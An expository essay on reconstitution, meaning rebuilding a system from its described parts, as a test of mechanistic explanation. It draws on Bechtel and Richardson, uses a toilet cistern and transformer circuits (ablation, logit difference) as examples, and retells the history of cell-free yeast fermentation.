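# Reconstitution as a test of mechanistic explanation, in biology and in neural networks

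## Parts, operations and circuits

A mechanistic account explains what a system does by naming its parts, what each part does, and how they are organised. Biologists have explained fermentation, protein synthesis and the beating heart this way, and computer scientists have begun to do the same for artificial neural networks. Reconstitution tests such an account by rebuilding a system from only the parts and organisation the account describes, then checking whether the behaviour appears. Biochemists have long done this in test tubes. Researchers who study neural networks do something similar when they switch off most of a network and measure how closely the remainder reproduces the behaviour of the whole, which they call faithfulness.

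Much of the vocabulary comes from philosophers of biology, especially from William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993). The book examines how scientists arrive at mechanistic explanations, and how they sometimes support one by building an artificial system to show that the proposed mechanism could produce the phenomenon. The terms are easiest to learn from a common household machine.

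### A toilet cistern

When someone flushes a toilet, the tank refills to the same level as before and then stops filling. This is the *phenomenon*, the behaviour of a whole system that somebody wants to explain. A common type of tank contains an inlet valve, a hollow float, and an arm that connects them. These are *parts*, and what a part does is its *operation*. The float rises and falls with the water, the arm transmits this movement to the valve, and the valve opens or closes the inlet.

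Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), count as parts only the components that figure in producing the phenomenon, which rules out the tank's lid and the maker's stamp. Explaining a different phenomenon would involve different parts. To explain why the bowl empties when the handle goes down, someone would need the handle and the outlet but not the float. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) makes the general point that relevance to the phenomenon determines what belongs to a mechanism.

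*Organisation* is the arrangement of the parts in space, time and causal order. The float has to sit in the same tank that the valve fills, and the hinge has to turn the right way, so that a rising float closes the valve. This creates a feedback loop in which incoming water lifts the float and the lifted float shuts off the water. If the linkage is reversed so that a rising float opens the valve, every part still works, but an empty tank stays empty and a half-full one overflows. The cistern's weight, by contrast, is the sum of its parts' weights, so it stays the same however they are arranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this contrast between organised systems and mere aggregates to explain what is distinctive about mechanisms.

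Cells contain loops with the same structure. In one that Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe, the breakdown of sugar produces the compound acetyl-CoA, which the next stage of metabolism uses. When the cell makes more than that stage can use, the surplus inhibits an enzyme earlier in the pathway, which slows production.

Rebuilding a mechanism also requires distinguishing its parts from its *background conditions*, which must hold for the parts to work but aren't in the account of how the mechanism works. A cistern needs water pressure in the supply pipe and a tank that doesn't leak, but neither is in the account of how the tank stops filling at the line. Similarly, yeast ferments only when glucose and a molecule called ADP are available and oxygen is not. Deciding what counts as background is partly a judgement, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that the surrounding circumstances often turn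 out to be a larger mechanism that contains the first.

The other distinction is between a mechanism and an account of it. The mechanism is the device in the tank, which refills the tank whether or not anyone has looked inside. The account is somebody's description or diagram of that device. It may be wrong, and a rebuild tests it.

### Decomposition and localisation

*Decomposition* means dividing a system's activity into simpler operations, or dividing the system itself into parts. Someone who has never lifted the cistern's lid can identify the operations, because refilling to a line requires something to let water in, something to register the level, and something to stop the flow. Someone with a screwdriver can divide the cistern into parts. Not every division produces useful parts. If the cistern were sawn into cubes, no cube would perform an operation that helps to explain the refilling.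 Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who take the point about cubes from the philosopher Carl Craver, use his term *working parts* for pieces that do perform such an operation.

*Localisation* assigns an operation to the part that performs it. For example, it assigns registering the level to the float and stopping the flow to the valve. Evidence for either the part or the operation also supports the other. For decades, microscopists suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, was an artefact of their staining methods. As late as 1949, the cell biologists Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it did not exist in living cells. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packs them for secretion, and this evidence of a function ended serious doubt that the structure was real.

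The easiest mistake is to attribute everything a system does to one part. Bechtel and Richardson call this simple or direct localisation, and they say it often guides the first account of a system but seldom holds up. For example, "the valve keeps the water at the line" is wrong because the valve stops the water but cannot detect its level. A single operation may also be carried out by something spread through the system, so a working part need not be one lump of matter.

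Decomposition also assumes that a small number of operations, with little interaction between them, add up to the behaviour. Researchers cannot know in advance whether this holds, so they make the assumption and check how closely it matches what the system does. A cistern fits the assumption well, because its float behaves the same way in a bucket as in the tank, and a researcher can study it there. Bechtel and Richardson call such systems component systems. In what they call an integrated system, the organisation helps to determine what each part does. They mention mitochondria, the structures in which cells harvest much of their energy. The ancestors of mitochondria were independent organisms, yet a biologist who ignored the surrounding cell could not now understand how a mitochondrion works. This matters for rebuilding because a part removed from an integrated system may no longer do what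 it did inside.

### Working from the parts, or from a guess

There are two broad ways to arrive at a mechanistic account. Bechtel and Richardson call them the analytic and the synthetic strategy.

In the *analytic strategy*, an investigator isolates the parts of a system and then finds out what each one does. This usually means disturbing the system, because its workings are hard to see while it runs smoothly. The investigator can inhibit a part and look for what goes missing. If the float is cut off, for example, water runs until it reaches the overflow. Another method is to stimulate a part and look for a surplus, as when pushing the float down in a full tank lets in fresh water. Nineteenth-century physiologists inhibited parts of the brain by destroying them, which they called ablation, while biochemists used poisons to inhibit the parts they studied.

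Removing a part shows what the rest of the system does without it. Working out what the part contributed takes a further inference and, in the end, an explanation of how all the parts interact. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory, in which a radio hums after a certain resistor is taken out. The hum is what the rest of the circuit does without the resistor. No part of the radio has the job of suppressing hum, and the resistor does something else, but a careless investigator might conclude that it is a hum-suppressor.

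In the *synthetic strategy*, the investigator conjectures a set of operations that would produce the behaviour, then looks for parts that perform them or checks the predictions of the whole scheme against the real system. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig used this strategy to work out a complete scheme of animal nutrition from little more than the chemical composition of food and waste. Because food is the more complex of the two, he assumed that animals only break substances down. The scheme fitted his data, but it was wrong, because animals also build up complex substances, as the physiologist Claude Bernard later showed. Even a good guess can be wrong because other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour. For example, a cistern could stop at the line because a timer shuts the valve after sixty seconds, and with steady water pressure it would look from outside just like one with a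 float.

In practice people need experiments on parts to constrain their guesses, and they need guesses to make sense of the experimental results. Bechtel and Richardson add that even using both does not guarantee success.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its *weights* are numbers set during training by many small automatic corrections, and they then stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers the calculation produces along the way, and these change with every input. The calculation runs in *layers*, each of which works on the output of earlier layers. Developers design the training but don't choose the weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) remark in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability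 is the field that tries to find those mechanisms.

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. Layers never erase the list, although a later layer can add numbers that cancel what an earlier one added.

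Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. An *attention head* moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores that token and the ones before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's running sum. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel. The other kind of component, usually called an MLP, works on each token's running sum separately.

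After the last layer, the model converts the running sum at the final token into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next. To get the probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should predict "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though "cabinet" is nearer. Suppose the logit for "are" is 15 and the logit for "is" is 12. The *logit difference* between the right answer and the wrong one is 15 − 12 = 3. The two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other, so "are" is e³, or about 20, times as likely as "is". A logit difference of 0 would mean that the two words are equally likely,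 and a negative one that "is" is more likely. Researchers like this measure because it isolates the choice between the two words. If only the logit for "in" rose, the probability of "are" would fall for a reason unrelated to grammar, but the logit difference would stay the same.

### Circuits and ablation

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. It is a mechanistic account of that behaviour, at least in outline. In an invented circuit for the sentence about keys, an attention head in an early layer attends from the token "cabinet" to "keys" and writes a mark for "plural subject" into the running sum. An MLP in a later layer reads the mark and raises the logit for "are". The phenomenon is the choice of verb, the parts are the head and the MLP, and the organisation is that the MLP reads what the head wrote earlier.

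*Ablation* in a network means overwriting a component's output while the rest of the calculation continues. Every component adds to the same running sum, so one can first estimate what each contributes directly to the logit difference (the estimate is approximate because the sum is rescaled just before the logits). Suppose the head contributes 0.2, the MLP 3.1, and everything else together −0.3, for a total of 3. The head's direct contribution is small, but overwriting its output with zeros also removes the plural mark. If the MLP then has nothing to respond to, its 3.1 is lost too, and the logit difference drops to −0.3, which slightly favours "is". Adding up direct contributions treats the network as an aggregate and leaves out the MLP's dependence on the head's output.

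The result depends on what replaces the head's real output. Zero removes the plural mark, but it also removes any constant amount that the head writes on every input and that later layers depend on. The head's average output over many sentences keeps the constant amount and loses what was particular to this sentence. An output taken from another input, such as "The key to the cabinet", also gives the later layers a signal that the subject is singular, and could push the logit difference well below zero. All three replacements have the same problem as the radio example. A head whose loss ruins the choice of verb might carry something more general, such as which word is the subject, and "plural detector" would then be as bad a name for it as "hum-suppressor" was for the resistor.

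Researchers who study neural networks also choose between starting from parts and starting from a guess. Sharkey and colleagues describe how researchers can either split a network into components and investigate the role of each, or begin with concepts and search for components that match. Guessing is particularly risky with networks because they may not solve problems as people do. For example, a small transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person might carry digits, but the transformer used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only afterwards.

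The difficulty with starting from parts is knowing what the parts are. Neurons (the single units within a layer) and attention heads are the obvious candidates, since engineers built the network out of them. But a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into these units. A head may be a working part, or it may be closer to an arbitrary piece, like one of the cubes sawn from the cistern. Anyone who describes a circuit as a list of heads is assuming that heads are working parts, whether or not they mean to.

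A physiologist who destroys a piece of brain cannot put it back, but anyone with a copy of a network can overwrite one component, restore it, and overwrite another on exactly the same input. Researchers can also reverse the usual ablation and overwrite everything except the proposed circuit. This is a kind of rebuild, and it lets them ask about networks what biochemists ask about cells. A plumber with a float, an arm, a valve and a correct diagram can build a second tank that fills to the line and stops. If someone names the parts of a living cell or a language model and says how they are organised, should it be possible to rebuild the behaviour from them?

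## Bechtel and Richardson's argument from a failed rebuild

Someone who says that certain parts, organised in a certain way, produce a behaviour has also claimed that those parts and that organisation are enough to produce it. If a builder assembles exactly what the account describes and the behaviour doesn't appear, something seems to be wrong with the account. Most of the material for this argument is in *Discovering Complexity*. In the book's second chapter Bechtel and Richardson don't set it out as a list of premises, and the failures they discuss there are mostly failures of an explanatory model to match a system, which need not involve building anything. But they do explain why such failures are useful, and it is a short step from a model that fails to a rebuild that fails. (The book also has a chapter called "Reconstituting the Phenomena", but that phrase refers to changing the description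 of the phenomenon, which is a separate matter.)

### Why a failure is informative

Bechtel and Richardson treat scientific discovery as a search through possible explanations, and there are usually far too many to try. They compare it with chess, where a game of 60 moves with about 30 legal choices at each has 30⁶⁰ possible paths, or roughly 10⁸⁸. People narrow the search by assuming in advance what a solution will look like, and decomposition and localisation are assumptions of this kind. An investigator who uses them is betting that the system divides into a few parts that affect one another only a little.

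Bets like this fail systematically. In the opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson give the example of DENDRAL, an early AI program that identified organic molecules from laboratory measurements. It was efficient because it considered only structures that met certain chemical constraints, which also made it useless outside organic chemistry. A shortcut fails where its assumption is false, so where it fails is a clue to how the system differs from what the investigator assumed.

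The same goes for decomposition, which researchers have to assume before they can check it. Bechtel and Richardson say that researchers often learn more from the failures than from the successes, because the failures lead them to further influences on the behaviour that nobody had considered. Failures also have logical value because they rule out the account under test, provided that nothing else is to blame, whereas a success leaves rival accounts possible. For example, a cistern with a timer stops at the line just as well as one with a float.

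### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Any system with these parts, performing these operations in this organisation, shows the phenomenon as long as the background conditions hold.
2. The rebuilt system has the parts, the operations and the organisation.
3. The background conditions hold.
4. The rebuilt system does not show the phenomenon.

Premise 1 is the account itself, the claim that the mechanism as described (M) and the background conditions (B) together guarantee the phenomenon (P). The other three premises are the builder's reports that M and B were present and P was absent. If all three reports are correct, the account is false or incomplete.

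A defender can deny that the account was meant to be as strong as premise 1. Perhaps the biologist claimed only to have found some of the parts involved, or offered a sketch with acknowledged gaps. A failed rebuild doesn't refute a claim like that, but the biologist then has to admit that the phenomenon still lacks a full explanation. The mechanism may also work only some of the time. If an account predicts that 60% of rebuilds will succeed, a single failure has a 40% chance even if the account is right, so it is weak evidence against the account. Five independent failures in a row would have a chance of 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so they would be strong evidence against it.

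Premise 2 assumes that the builder can check what the rebuilt system contains without relying on whether it produces the phenomenon. Operations are harder to check this way than parts, because a part can be present but damaged or idle. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's example of the heart, the chambers and valves have to be in the right places, and the chambers also have to contract and relax at the right moments. A rebuilt heart could have every chamber and valve but contract at random and pump hardly any blood. This failure would count against the biologist's account if the builder had followed it faithfully and it left out the timing, but if the account specified the timing, the builder would be at fault.

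The premise about background conditions is the easiest to abuse. After any failure, a defender can say that some unknown condition was missing, and nobody can prove otherwise. Critics can test this reply by asking the defender to name the condition, then supplying it and running the rebuild again. If the phenomenon then appears, the two sides can still disagree about whether the addition was a background condition or a part that the account left out. It seems reasonable to check whether the addition responds to the rest of the mechanism. For example, steady pressure in a cistern's supply pipe is a background condition, but if someone had to turn the pressure down as the tank filled, that person would be doing part of what the account was supposed to explain.

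Finally, the builder needs a standard for judging that the phenomenon is absent. If the water stops a centimetre below the line, the rebuild could be counted as a failure or as close enough. Bechtel and Richardson ask how closely a model approximates a system's behaviour, which is a matter of degree, but the argument depends on a yes-or-no verdict. Somebody has to decide how close is close enough, preferably before seeing the result.

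### What may be wrong with the account

If all the builder's reports stand up, the account has a defect, but the failure alone doesn't show which one.

The simplest defect is a missing part. If an account lists the cistern's float and valve but not the arm between them, a builder who follows it will get a float that rises without closing the valve. The account is incomplete, though everything in it may be correct.

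An account can also list every part and be wrong about what one of them does. A builder who believes the float is a weight that steadies the arm might replace it with a lump of brass, which works equally well as a weight. The brass stays at the bottom as the water rises, so the valve stays open and the tank overflows. Bechtel and Richardson use the term *false localisation* when a system does have distinct components, but the investigator has divided it into the wrong ones or assigned the operations wrongly.

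Missing organisation is harder to notice on paper. A list of float, arm and valve can give the correct operation for each and still omit which way the hinge should turn. Someone who has seen a working cistern will supply that detail without thinking. A builder who has only the written account may get it wrong, and the overflow then reveals a detail that the writer knew but left out.

The last possibility is that the account is at the wrong level. An accurate description of the cistern as plastic, brass and rubber would not help a builder make a tank that stops filling. Bechtel and Richardson mention a case from chemistry. The forces that hold atoms together in molecules are not enough to explain how large molecules in a cell react with one another. Explaining those reactions also requires much weaker forces, such as hydrogen bonds, as chemists have understood since work by Linus Pauling and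 Max Delbrück in 1940.

A researcher has to change one thing at a time to find out which defect is responsible. If putting back one more component restores the phenomenon, a part was probably missing. If the same components work when connected differently, the organisation was wrong. Bechtel and Richardson also allow that no such repair may work, because the system doesn't divide into separate components, or only barely does.

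### From a sack of rice to a living cell

Bechtel and Richardson place systems on a scale according to how much their organisation matters. *Aggregative* systems are at one end, and the behaviour of the whole system is the sum of what its parts do. The tests for this come from the philosopher William Wimsatt. The weight of a sack of rice passes all of them. Swapping one grain for a similar one makes no difference, adding grains changes the amount but not the kind of result, and the total stays the same when the rice is divided into piles and recombined. The grains also don't affect one another's weight. Bechtel and Richardson put most emphasis on this absence of interaction, and think that a system that meets this condition will generally pass the other tests.

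Few interesting systems behave like the sum of their parts measured separately. In the retina, for example, an active nerve cell reduces the activity of its neighbours, which is called lateral inhibition. Suppose two neighbouring cells would each have an activity of 10 if stimulated alone, and each reduces the other's activity by 2 when both are active. Adding the separate measurements predicts a total of 20, but the pair produces 16. Both measurements were accurate, but adding them ignores the inhibition between the cells.

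*Component* systems, such as the cistern, come next on the scale. Their parts behave the same way on a bench as in the tank. Bechtel and Richardson equate them with what Herbert Simon called *nearly decomposable* systems, in which each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. For example, if two cisterns share a supply pipe, the level in each tank depends mainly on its own float and valve. When both are filling, each fills more slowly, but the effect on one tank depends only on how much water the other draws, not on the details of the other's float and hinge.

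Wimsatt suggested measuring this by comparing the strength of interactions within subsystems with the strength of those between them. For Bechtel and Richardson, such a measure would estimate the likely error in a prediction that treats the parts as separate. It also helps in judging how closely a rebuild must match the original. Suppose a cistern fills in 66 seconds while its neighbour is filling and in 60 seconds when rebuilt alone in a workshop. An account that ignores the neighbour is out by about 9%, and a builder who knew how strongly the pipe connects the two would expect an error of about this size. The rebuild therefore hasn't shown that anything is wrong with the account of the float and valve.

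The systems at the far end are *integrated*, meaning that their organisation helps determine what the parts themselves do. Feedback may correct a part so continuously that it has no settled behaviour of its own. Fermentation turned out to be more integrated than the chain of separate steps early biochemists had described. In a later chapter, Bechtel and Richardson consider networks of interconnected units, in which it is less clear that individual parts have identifiable jobs at all.

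Rebuilding gets harder along this scale for two reasons. The first is that a builder has to know more. Bechtel and Richardson use an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who asked how many numbers it takes to describe the genetic make-up of a population. If *n* genes with *a* versions each are inherited independently, it is enough to know how common each version is, which takes *n*(*a* − 1) numbers. If the genes are linked, so that versions of different genes tend to be inherited together, it is necessary to know how common each combination is, which takes *aⁿ* − 1 numbers. For ten genes with two versions each, that means 10 numbers if the genes are independent and 1,023 if they are linked. What a builder has to know grows in the same way when the interactions must be right.

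The other reason is that taking an integrated system apart may change the parts. Bechtel and Richardson explain this with a distinction from the biologist Clifford Grobstein. Baboons often forage in groups but can also forage alone, so a baboon can still function away from its group. Some flowering plants depend entirely on a particular insect for pollination, and the insect may feed on nothing else. Cells in a complex animal are more like the plant and the insect, because they survive outside the body only under very special conditions. Premise 2 may be false for such systems, because the builder can include every part the account lists and some of them may no longer perform the operations they performed in the original system. A failed rebuild could then mean that the account is wrong, or that it is right about parts that have since changed. To tell which, the builder has to measure what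 each part does in the rebuilt system rather than rely on what it did before.

Simon was optimistic about how often this will happen, and argued that nature tends to build in separable pieces. One of his reasons was that the forces at different levels differ greatly in strength. The forces inside an atomic nucleus involve energies of about 140 million electron volts, those that bind atoms into molecules about 5 electron volts, and those that fold large molecules into shape about 0.5 electron volts. With gaps of this size, the pieces at one level stay intact while weaker forces arrange them at the next.

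Simon's other reason was a story about two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds them from stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, and the other has to fit all 1,000 parts before anything will hold together. Interruptions destroy whatever isn't yet stable. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker completes a given sub-assembly 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), while the second completes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Simon concluded that complex organisms are far more likely to evolve if they are made of stable sub-assemblies. If so, anyone trying to rebuild one could make and check one sub-assembly at a time.

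Bechtel and Richardson accept that separable systems may evolve more easily, but deny that this settles how separable those systems remain. They follow Wimsatt and the biologist Richard Levins, who pointed out that parts that have come together can specialise and adapt to one another, and so lose their independence, as mitochondria have. This seems the stronger argument about rebuilding, because a biochemist has to work with the cell as it is now.

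*Decomposing complexity*, a later thesis on how biochemists explain the dynamics of chemical pathways, takes up Bechtel and Richardson's challenge that pathways lack the modular structure that the study of isolated parts assumes. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, a follow-up to a 2013 paper by Silberstein and Chemero, makes the broader claim that most complex biological systems violate the assumptions of both localization and decomposition, because what the parts do depends on their context and on system-wide constraints. If that is right, failed rebuilds should be common in biology, and many will reveal more about the limits of decomposition than about the particular account under test.

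### Removing, stimulating and rebuilding

Reconstitution tests whether the parts on an investigator's list are enough to produce the phenomenon. The experiments that usually come before it can't show this. Bechtel and Richardson call those experiments *inhibitory* when they disable a part and *excitatory* when they stimulate one, as biochemists do when they inject a compound they suspect is an intermediate step in a pathway. Both kinds can show that a part makes a difference, but they leave the rest of the system in place, including everything the investigator doesn't know about.

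Removing a part can also mislead, whether the effect is small or large. Living systems often compensate for damage, as cells do when their enzymes repair broken DNA, so an important part may seem unimportant. In other cases removal has a dramatic effect, but the part is only indirectly connected with it. Removing the resistor from Gregory's radio makes the radio hum every time, but it is still wrong to call the resistor a "hum-suppressor".

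A rebuild tests a claim about what a part does only if the builder relies on that claim in choosing or making the part. Suppose the resistor is labelled a hum suppressor but actually keeps a neighbouring component at the right voltage. A builder who copies the radio wire for wire, resistor included, will get a working radio and learn nothing about whether the label is correct. A builder who trusts the label could instead replace the resistor with a device that does suppress hum. The neighbouring component would then be at the wrong voltage, and the radio would probably play badly or not at all, exposing the mistake.

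Bechtel and Richardson note that inhibitory and excitatory studies may create effects that never occur in normal operation. Rebuilding has a similar problem. A rebuilt system is artificial, and its parts may do things that they never do in the original system. The methods work best together, because removal and stimulation suggest which parts belong to the mechanism, and a rebuild checks whether those parts are enough to produce the behavior.

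### How strong is the demand?

Some people who have adopted this view of explanation do not think a mechanistic account needs a rebuild. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) applies the view to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable. Following Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2013), he describes *recomposition* as an optional stage of discovery, in which scientists may combine what they have learned about the parts into a mathematical or computational model. Elsewhere in the paper, he lists recomposition alongside decomposition and localisation as a way researchers understand a neural network's components, without suggesting that it matters less than the others. This is a little hard to reconcile with his describing it as optional.

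Reconstitution can reasonably be called optional in discovery, because scientists can learn a great deal about a mechanism before anyone can rebuild it, and sometimes no one ever can. Calling it optional is less convincing as a standard for accepting a finished account. Bechtel (1986) wrote in *Building interlevel pathways* that identifying the units that contribute to a function is an important part of explanation but not the only part. A list of parts and their operations does not establish whether together they produce the phenomenon.

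Bechtel and Abrahamsen give another reason for wanting more than a catalogue. A diagram of a mechanism is static, so readers have to imagine the parts moving. They describe the psychologist Mary Hegarty's experiments, in which people solved problems about simple pulley systems. The pulleys all moved at once, but people worked out their motion one pulley at a time, and had more trouble reasoning backwards through the system than forwards. When many parts act on one another, even experts lose track, and scientists turn to scale models and computer simulations. An account can therefore seem sufficient to every reader and still fail when tested in a scale model or simulation, and the feeling that it makes sense is less reliable the more the parts interact.

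Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, want researchers to study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms. They define recomposition as rebuilding a system using knowledge of its functions, and they include it among the activities that researchers repeat and coordinate as their understanding grows. They don't present it as a test that every explanation must pass, but they set a demanding goal, which is to understand how a system works as a whole so that people can anticipate what it will do in situations nobody has tried.

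Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An ordinary explanation method could highlight the label as the part of the image that mattered, but this wouldn't explain why CLIP went by the label and ignored the apple. Researchers found the explanation inside the network, in units that respond both to images and to written words. Kästner and Crook argue that this kind of knowledge lets people predict how CLIP will treat other labelled objects. Whether an explanation can support such predictions depends a good deal on whether the units it describes are enough to produce the behaviour, which a list of relevant units can't show.

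Rabiza's recomposition produces a model, which could be a set of equations. A model can show whether the operations, *as described*, would produce the phenomenon. If they wouldn't, the description has a gap. But the modeller stipulates what each part does, so the model may produce the phenomenon even if the real parts do something else and the account is wrong. To check what the real parts do, someone has to build with them.

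## Rebuilding biological systems in the test tube and in simulation

Biochemists were breaking cells open and trying to get the contents to work long before philosophers wrote about mechanistic explanation. One of the longest-running cases is alcoholic fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. The first attempts were made in the 1840s, and biochemists took about a century to explain why broken yeast cells behaved differently from living ones.

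### Fermentation without cells

Nineteenth-century chemists and biologists disagreed about whether fermentation needed a living cell. Liebig thought it was ordinary chemistry. Louis Pasteur found that yeast grew whenever fermentation took place, and concluded that fermentation depended on the life of the cell. In his Nobel lecture, *Cell-Free Fermentation*, the chemist Eduard Buchner recalled that Pasteur's experiments had ended the dispute.

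The obvious test was to destroy the cells and see whether the remains still fermented sugar. In 1846 Lüdersdorff ground a gram of yeast for an hour, added it to sugar solution and got no gas. A repeat in Liebig's laboratory, with six hours of grinding, also failed. These failures looked like good evidence that only living yeast could ferment sugar, but the chemists replied that long grinding in air had altered the yeast, which now turned sugar into lactic acid instead. In terms of the argument from a failed rebuild, they were denying that the parts still worked. Later work suggests they were right.

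Pasteur also tried grinding and freezing yeast, without success. He may have been unlucky in his choice of yeast, because a strain from a Paris brewery later gave inactive extracts no matter how researchers prepared them.

Buchner's success was partly an accident. In 1896 he and his brother Hans wanted the contents of yeast cells for medical experiments. They mixed yeast with sand and kieselguhr, an absorbent powdered earth, and ground the mixture for only two or three minutes, until it had the consistency of dough. They squeezed out the juice in a hydraulic press. The juice spoiled quickly, so they added sugar to preserve it, and Buchner noticed that the sugar was fermenting.

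He published the result in 1897. The juice fermented several kinds of sugar even after he had passed it through a fine filter or added chloroform, but heating it to 50°C destroyed its power completely. Buchner concluded that fermentation does not need the whole apparatus of the cell, and attributed it to a single dissolved substance, an enzyme he called *zymase*. (An enzyme is a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up.)

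Several laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and at first got inactive juice, though some succeeded within a year. Some critics suggested that the juice contained fragments of living matter too small to see. But Buchner and his colleagues could dry the juice to a powder, heat it to 85°C for eight hours, dissolve it again and still get fermentation, even though living matter does not normally survive such treatment.

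The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that fermentation requires a living cell. It is much weaker evidence for Buchner's claim that a single enzyme, zymase, causes fermentation, because the juice held more than half the contents of the cells, including many unidentified substances. Bechtel, in *Building Interlevel Theories*, says that Buchner's account was oversimplified in the opposite direction from the biological one it replaced. Buchner's account is an example of simple localisation. A few of his contemporaries argued for several enzymes, but they also believed that these enzymes were linked together in living protoplasm, and chemists rejected the two ideas together.

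### What the juice lacked

The juice fermented sugar far more slowly than living yeast. Juice from English brewing yeast gave off at most about 3 ml of carbon dioxide in five minutes, while the living yeast needed to make that juice gave off about 126 ml. The juice also stopped fermenting after a few days, with sugar left over. Buchner thought it stopped because a digestive enzyme in the juice was destroying the zymase.

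In London, Arthur Harden and William Young tried to protect the zymase from digestion by adding boiled juice, which they expected to contain substances that would slow the digestive enzyme. An equal volume of boiled juice doubled the amount of carbon dioxide, but the increase did not match how much digestion slowed. Harden and Young traced most of the increase to two other ingredients, neither of which was in the single-enzyme account.

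They found the first by separating the juice into two fractions, and published the work in 1906. They used a pressure of 50 atmospheres to force the juice through a film of gelatin, which held back large molecules, including the enzymes, and let small ones through. Neither fraction fermented glucose alone, but the recombined mixture was almost as active as the original juice. Boiled juice could replace the small-molecule fraction. In one test, a gram of the dried residue in 25 ml of water produced no gas from sugar, while the same amount with 25 ml of boiled juice produced 364 ml.

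This is a more informative test than Buchner's because it shows that something in each fraction is necessary. If zymase were enough by itself, the large-molecule fraction should have fermented sugar. Harden and Young called the missing ingredient the *co-enzyme*. It could withstand boiling, and it was not simply phosphate, because adding phosphate to the inactive residue did not restore fermentation. The biochemist Otto Meyerhof's 1917 paper, *Über das Vorkommen des Coferments der alkoholischen Hefegärung im Muskelgewebe*, described their result and reported that muscle also contains the co-enzyme. The co-enzyme was itself a mixture, which later chemists had to separate. Bechtel recounts that in 1931 Meyerhof and his colleagues recognised that one critical component was ATP, the molecule that cells use to transfer energy.

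The other ingredient was phosphate. Buchner had noticed that adding it increased fermentation, but thought this was because it made the juice more alkaline. He usually weighed his flasks once a day, whereas Harden and Young measured the gas every few minutes, so they saw a brief burst that he had missed. In one experiment, juice with plenty of glucose was producing a steady 1.4 ml of carbon dioxide every five minutes. When phosphate was added, the rate rose to about 9.5 ml, then fell back to 1.4 within about an hour. The extra gas came to 38 ml, close to the 38.9 ml expected if each unit of phosphate led to one extra molecule of carbon dioxide. A second dose produced the same burst.

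The phosphate was therefore taking part in a chemical reaction with a fixed ratio. Harden and Young found that it ended up attached to sugar, in a compound called hexosediphosphate, and wrote the overall reaction like this (leaving out water):

2 sugar + 2 phosphate → 2 carbon dioxide + 2 alcohol + hexosediphosphate

When the free phosphate ran out, fermentation could continue only as fast as another enzyme released phosphate from the hexosediphosphate. Adding phosphate as the juice used it up kept the rate at about five times its usual level for over an hour, though this was still well below the rate in living yeast.

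### Why the juice slowed down

Harden and Young's explanation of the slowing fitted their measurements, but it wrongly treated hexosediphosphate as a by-product that tied up phosphate, when it is an intermediate in fermentation. Biochemists at the time assumed that any intermediate must ferment as fast as sugar itself, and hexosediphosphate fermented very slowly in the juice. Bechtel points out that this rule looks reasonable but misled them, because making the juice had destroyed important enzymes. Harden and Young mistook the effect of this damage to the rebuilt system for a property of normal fermentation.

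For years afterwards, most researchers favoured a pathway through methylglyoxal, a compound without phosphate. Methylglyoxal broke the same rule, since living yeast could not ferment it at all, but they excused this as an effect of adding it from outside the cell. In the early 1930s, Gustav Embden proposed that the intermediates carried phosphate, and put hexosediphosphate on the main path. Meyerhof proposed that phosphate passing to and from ATP linked the reactions that release energy with those that need it. By the end of the decade, researchers had combined the two proposals into roughly the pathway that textbooks still give.

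The later scheme also explains Harden and Young's equation. When ATP gives up one phosphate group it becomes ADP, and fermentation of one glucose molecule goes through two stages:

1. glucose + 2 ATP → hexosediphosphate + 2 ADP
2. hexosediphosphate + 2 phosphate + 4 ADP → 2 alcohol + 2 carbon dioxide + 4 ATP

The two stages together use two ATP and make four. In a living cell, growth and other work use the two extra ATP, which returns ADP and free phosphate to the second stage. In the juice, very little besides the first stage uses ATP, so the extra ATP goes into converting another glucose molecule into hexosediphosphate. Adding that third reaction to the other two cancels out the ATP and ADP and leaves exactly the equation that Harden and Young had found by measuring gas. The juice slows down because the second stage needs free phosphate, and the phosphate is now stuck in hexosediphosphate.

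In 1945 Meyerhof traced the problem to too little activity of ATPases, the enzymes that split ATP into ADP and phosphate. The extract had lost much of this activity during preparation. When he added an ATP-splitting enzyme from potatoes, fermentation continued at a high rate instead of falling off.

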